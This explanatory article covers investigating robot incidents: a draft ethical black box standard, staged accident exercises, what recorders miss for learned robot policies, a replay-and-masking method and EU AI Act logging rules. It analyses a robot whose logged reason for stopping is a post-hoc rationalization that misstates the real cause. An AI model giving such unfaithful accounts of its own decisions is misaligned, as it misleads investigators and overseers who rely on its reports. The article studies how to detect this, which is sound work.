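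*A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes a recorder that receives data from the robot but sends none back, so that recording can't affect the robot's behavior. The draft lists answering "Why did you just do that?" among the recorder's uses, but a footnote acknowledges that a robot that consulted its own recorder would break this one-way rule. A separate explainer that reads a copy of the data would avoid the problem. Winfield calls the draft incomplete because it covers only which data to save and in what format.

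### What the staged accidents showed

The RoboTIPS researchers tested the recorder by staging accidents with volunteers and asking investigators who did not know the script to work out what had happened. In 2022, they twice staged a version of Rose's accident with Pepper, a humanoid robot that followed a preset program. Both times, the investigators correctly identified the robot's role from the scene, the interviews and the recorded data. A 2023 exercise concerned a girl's distress over a toy robot dog whose behavior had changed, partly because of a software virus. For ethical reasons, the researchers staged only the investigation. According to RoboTIPS (2025), the investigators again found the cause of the robot's misbehavior.

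*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail the most informative exercise, which took place in February 2024. In the scenario, a warehouse worker called Paul wears a powered exoskeleton that helps him lift boxes. He gets into a scuffle with his colleague Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Later, Paul is working alone when a box drops on his face and knocks him out. Paul says the exoskeleton stopped responding. A senior manager thinks Paul was upset after the scuffle and probably made a wrong movement.

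The manager's explanation was plausible and fit what people had seen. Without a recorder, an investigator might well have preferred it, since Paul had an obvious interest in blaming the machine. But the recorder saved 12 readings every second, and all of them dropped to zero when Paul fell. The investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were correct, because the organizers had planned to disconnect it.

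The investigators had much less success with the scuffle. Mike said that Paul had pushed him, and Paul denied it. The recorder showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms then, which suggested that Paul was telling the truth. But a fault that day had kept the recorder from saving the signals from Paul's muscles, so they had little confidence in this conclusion and could not determine whether Mike had been pushed or had tripped.

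The paper calls the zeros unambiguous evidence of a power loss, but it also acknowledges that a row of zeros could mean the recorder had failed. It recommends logging a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot is on and working. Paul's statement that the exoskeleton stopped responding supported the power loss explanation, because a broken recorder would not have caused that.

Afterwards, the investigators said they should have examined the data before the interviews to ask better questions. They also saw a risk in that order, because incomplete logs can be persuasive but misleading. They found the data hard to interpret and wanted a tool that could plot it or play it back. A language model could make such data easier to read, but the HEXAR tests showed that a model with complete logs can still attribute a failure to the wrong part of a robot, so an investigator would need the plots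 as well as the model's explanation.

Human witnesses also give incomplete accounts. Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021), in *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, interviewed online 22 people who each played a neighbor finding Rose on the floor. Her robot told each of them that it could not connect to the internet. Minutes later, the interviewer asked what they had seen and what the robot had said or done. Several did not mention that the robot had spoken to them or moved closer, even when asked directly. Some offered theories instead, such as that the robot had tipped over the stool Rose was standing on. A recorder would have saved the robot's words and movements but might not have shown that Rose was on the floor.

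These exercises show that investigators can combine testimony and recorded data to reach the right answer. The researchers did not give the same cases to investigators without the recorder's data, so we can't tell how much the recorder added. They also did not test the recorder on a robot with a learned policy, where the cause may be much harder to find in the data.

### What the recorder would miss in a learned policy

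Suppose the delivery robot runs on a vision-language-action model and has a recorder that follows the 2022 draft. The investigator's best chance of finding out why the robot stopped is to rerun the same policy on the same input. The draft omits several things needed to do this.

The largest is the input. The draft suggests saving motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds and camera images every ten seconds, or less often. A robot moving at one metre per second travels ten metres between images. If its policy chooses five actions per second, it makes 50 choices in that time, and the reflection may not appear in any saved image. The investigator needs the exact images that went into the network, after any cropping or resizing, together with the instruction and any earlier images or text it received. Saving all of this continuously would take a lot of storage, but a recorder could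 keep only the last minute at full detail and protect it from overwriting whenever the robot stops unexpectedly or hits something. Some car recorders keep as little as 30 seconds of data.

The investigator also needs the exact version of the model. The draft has an optional field for the robot's version, but a manufacturer can replace the network without changing anything else about the robot. The record should therefore identify the exact weights, and the manufacturer has to keep a copy of them. The appliedAI Institute's engineering guide *Record-Keeping* recommends identifiers that let engineers trace a model back to its training data. This would help investigators find out why training produced a policy that stops for reflections, which they can't learn from the robot's log.

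If the policy chooses actions partly at random, the record should include the sampling settings, such as the temperature and the seed (the number that starts the random generator). With the wrong temperature, the policy might stop far more or less often in a rerun than it would have in the corridor. Manufacturers could put these details in a field that the draft leaves for them to define, but they would probably do it in different ways, which a common standard is supposed to prevent.

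The draft has text fields. A model that writes "A person is crossing the doorway, so I will wait" before it stops could save that sentence as the reason for its decision, in the same field where a modular robot would put "obstacle detected". The modular robot's entry can record the condition that triggered the stop, while the model's sentence may have had no effect on the stop. An investigator can't distinguish the two kinds of entry by their format.

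Text that the robot produces later needs its own label. If the manager asks an hour later why the robot stopped, the answer could go in the draft's field for replies to users, and the time stamp would show that it came afterwards. But once someone copies the answer into an incident file, readers can easily mistake it for the robot's original reasoning.

| Kind of text | Could it have influenced the stop? | What the recorder should save with it |
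|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the action | Yes, if the policy received it as input | The rest of the input and the action that followed |
| Explanation written after the action | No | The question, the model that answered, and every record it received |

Reasoning that was part of the policy's input may have caused the behavior, and an investigator can test this by replacing the reasoning and running the policy again. An explanation written afterward can at most describe the cause. If it mentions a pedestrian, the investigator needs the prompt to tell whether the pedestrian came from the log or from the person asking.

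Copying a robot's explanation can make one guess look like several pieces of evidence. Suppose the manager pastes the robot's answer into an incident form, and an AI assistant later summarizes the form for the insurer. The investigator now has three documents that give a pedestrian as the cause, all based on the same guess. If each document lists its sources, the investigator can discover this in minutes.

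### Replaying the stop 50 times

Now suppose the recorder saved everything the policy received just before the stop. The investigator loads the same version of the model with the same temperature and runs it 50 times on the recorded input, using a different random seed each time. In each run, the model writes new reasoning and then chooses an action. The investigator then repeats the test with the person masked out of the images, and again with the reflection masked and the person left in. In a last test, the images are the original ones, but the investigator replaces the model's reasoning with "The doorway is clear, so I will continue" before it chooses the action. The results are invented:

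| Input | Stops in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Original recording | 46 |
| Person masked | 45 |
| Reflection masked | 4 |
| Original images, reasoning replaced | 44 |

The policy stopped in 46 runs, so stopping was its usual response to this input. If it had stopped in only three, the original stop would have been largely due to chance, and no feature of the scene would explain it well.

Masking the person made almost no difference. A gap of one stop in 50 could easily be chance, though so few runs could also hide a real difference of about ten percentage points in either direction. The person may therefore have had a small effect, but the robot would very probably have stopped anyway. Masking the reflection nearly eliminated the stops, although the person was still in the picture. On this evidence, the reflection caused the stop, and the reason in the log was wrong.

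The model might still have mistaken the reflection for a person, written that a person was crossing, and stopped because of that sentence. The last test makes this unlikely, since the robot stopped 44 times even when its reasoning stated that the doorway was clear. Song and colleagues' driving models also kept to their plans after a similar swap. The sentence was therefore a post-hoc rationalization. If the replacement had cut the stops to five, the investigator would have concluded instead that the sentence was false about the scene but helped to cause the stop.

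The replay also affects the recommendations. A mat or a different lamp would solve the problem at this doorway, but the manufacturer would need to test the policy on other shiny floors. Finding out whether the robot stops for someone directly in its path requires a separate test, preferably with a dummy.

### What a replay can't settle

Masking also adds a grey patch unlike anything in the policy's training, and the policy may react to the patch itself. In the test with the person masked, the robot might have stopped because the patch looked like an obstacle. The investigator can check this by masking both the person and the reflection. If the robot then drives on, the patch over the person isn't enough to stop it.

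The test with the reflection masked could have the opposite problem, because covering part of the floor might itself make the robot drive on. The investigator can check this by leaving the reflection visible and covering an equally large piece of floor next to it. If the covering has no effect of its own, the robot should still stop about 46 times. Filling the gap with realistic floor usually looks better than a grey patch, but image-editing software can leave traces that a network detects even though people don't see them. If several ways of removing the reflection give similar results, the conclusion is much safer.

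A recording also doesn't change in response to the robot's actions. If the policy drives on where the original robot stopped, the next recorded image still shows the view from the stopping point. So the replay is good evidence of what the policy would choose at that moment, but it can't reliably show what would have happened over the next ten seconds. A simulator can generate new views, but the results depend on how well it reproduces a lamp shining on a polished floor.

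The investigator could return to the corridor with the robot but can't recreate the original scene exactly. The person will walk a little differently, the evening light will have changed, and someone may have polished the floor. A physical test can still show whether the robot stops at the reflection under similar conditions. If it does, and then drives through once a mat covers the spot, the replay and the corridor test support each other despite their different weaknesses.

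Neither test covers the whole incident. Perhaps the robot had stopped at that doorway every evening for a month and nobody had reported it, or the manufacturer had never tested it on polished floors. Investigators in aviation and healthcare routinely look for such failures in an organization's defenses, and they need interviews and maintenance records to find them.

### What the rules require companies to record

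An investigator can run these tests only if someone has saved the input and the model. In the European Union, the main general rule on AI logs is Article 12 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must include events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and oversee its use. The article's general requirements are defined by these purposes, not by a list of data such as camera images or model weights, so companies have considerable freedom over what to save.

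These requirements don't apply yet. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products under Annex I apply from 2 August 2028. An amendment adopted in July 2026 postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out.

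The same amendment affects many robots because, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, AI in machinery will no longer fall under the AI Act's full set of high-risk rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, including those on logs and on reporting serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

The meaning of "safety component" partly determines which parts of a robot these rules will cover. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrows the term to AI that its provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and excludes AI that serves only for user assistance, automation or convenience. A program that detects obstacles to prevent collisions could therefore qualify, while a separate language model that explains the robot's stops to a manager probably would not.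 A single network that steers the robot both to deliver parcels and to avoid people is harder to classify.

Logs of AI systems already tend to cover some of what the 2022 draft standard leaves out. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, typical logs cover inputs, outputs, times, model versions, errors and calls to other software. The paper argues that this still isn't enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. In Rose's case, the log showed that the robot had asked aloud for help with its connection, but not that Rose probably didn't understand the request.

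Article 12 covers logs, but its general requirements don't include separate labels for reasoning written before an action and explanations written afterward. A building owner who wants those labels, or a record of the exact input and model version behind every unexpected stop, would be wise to require them in the purchase contract.
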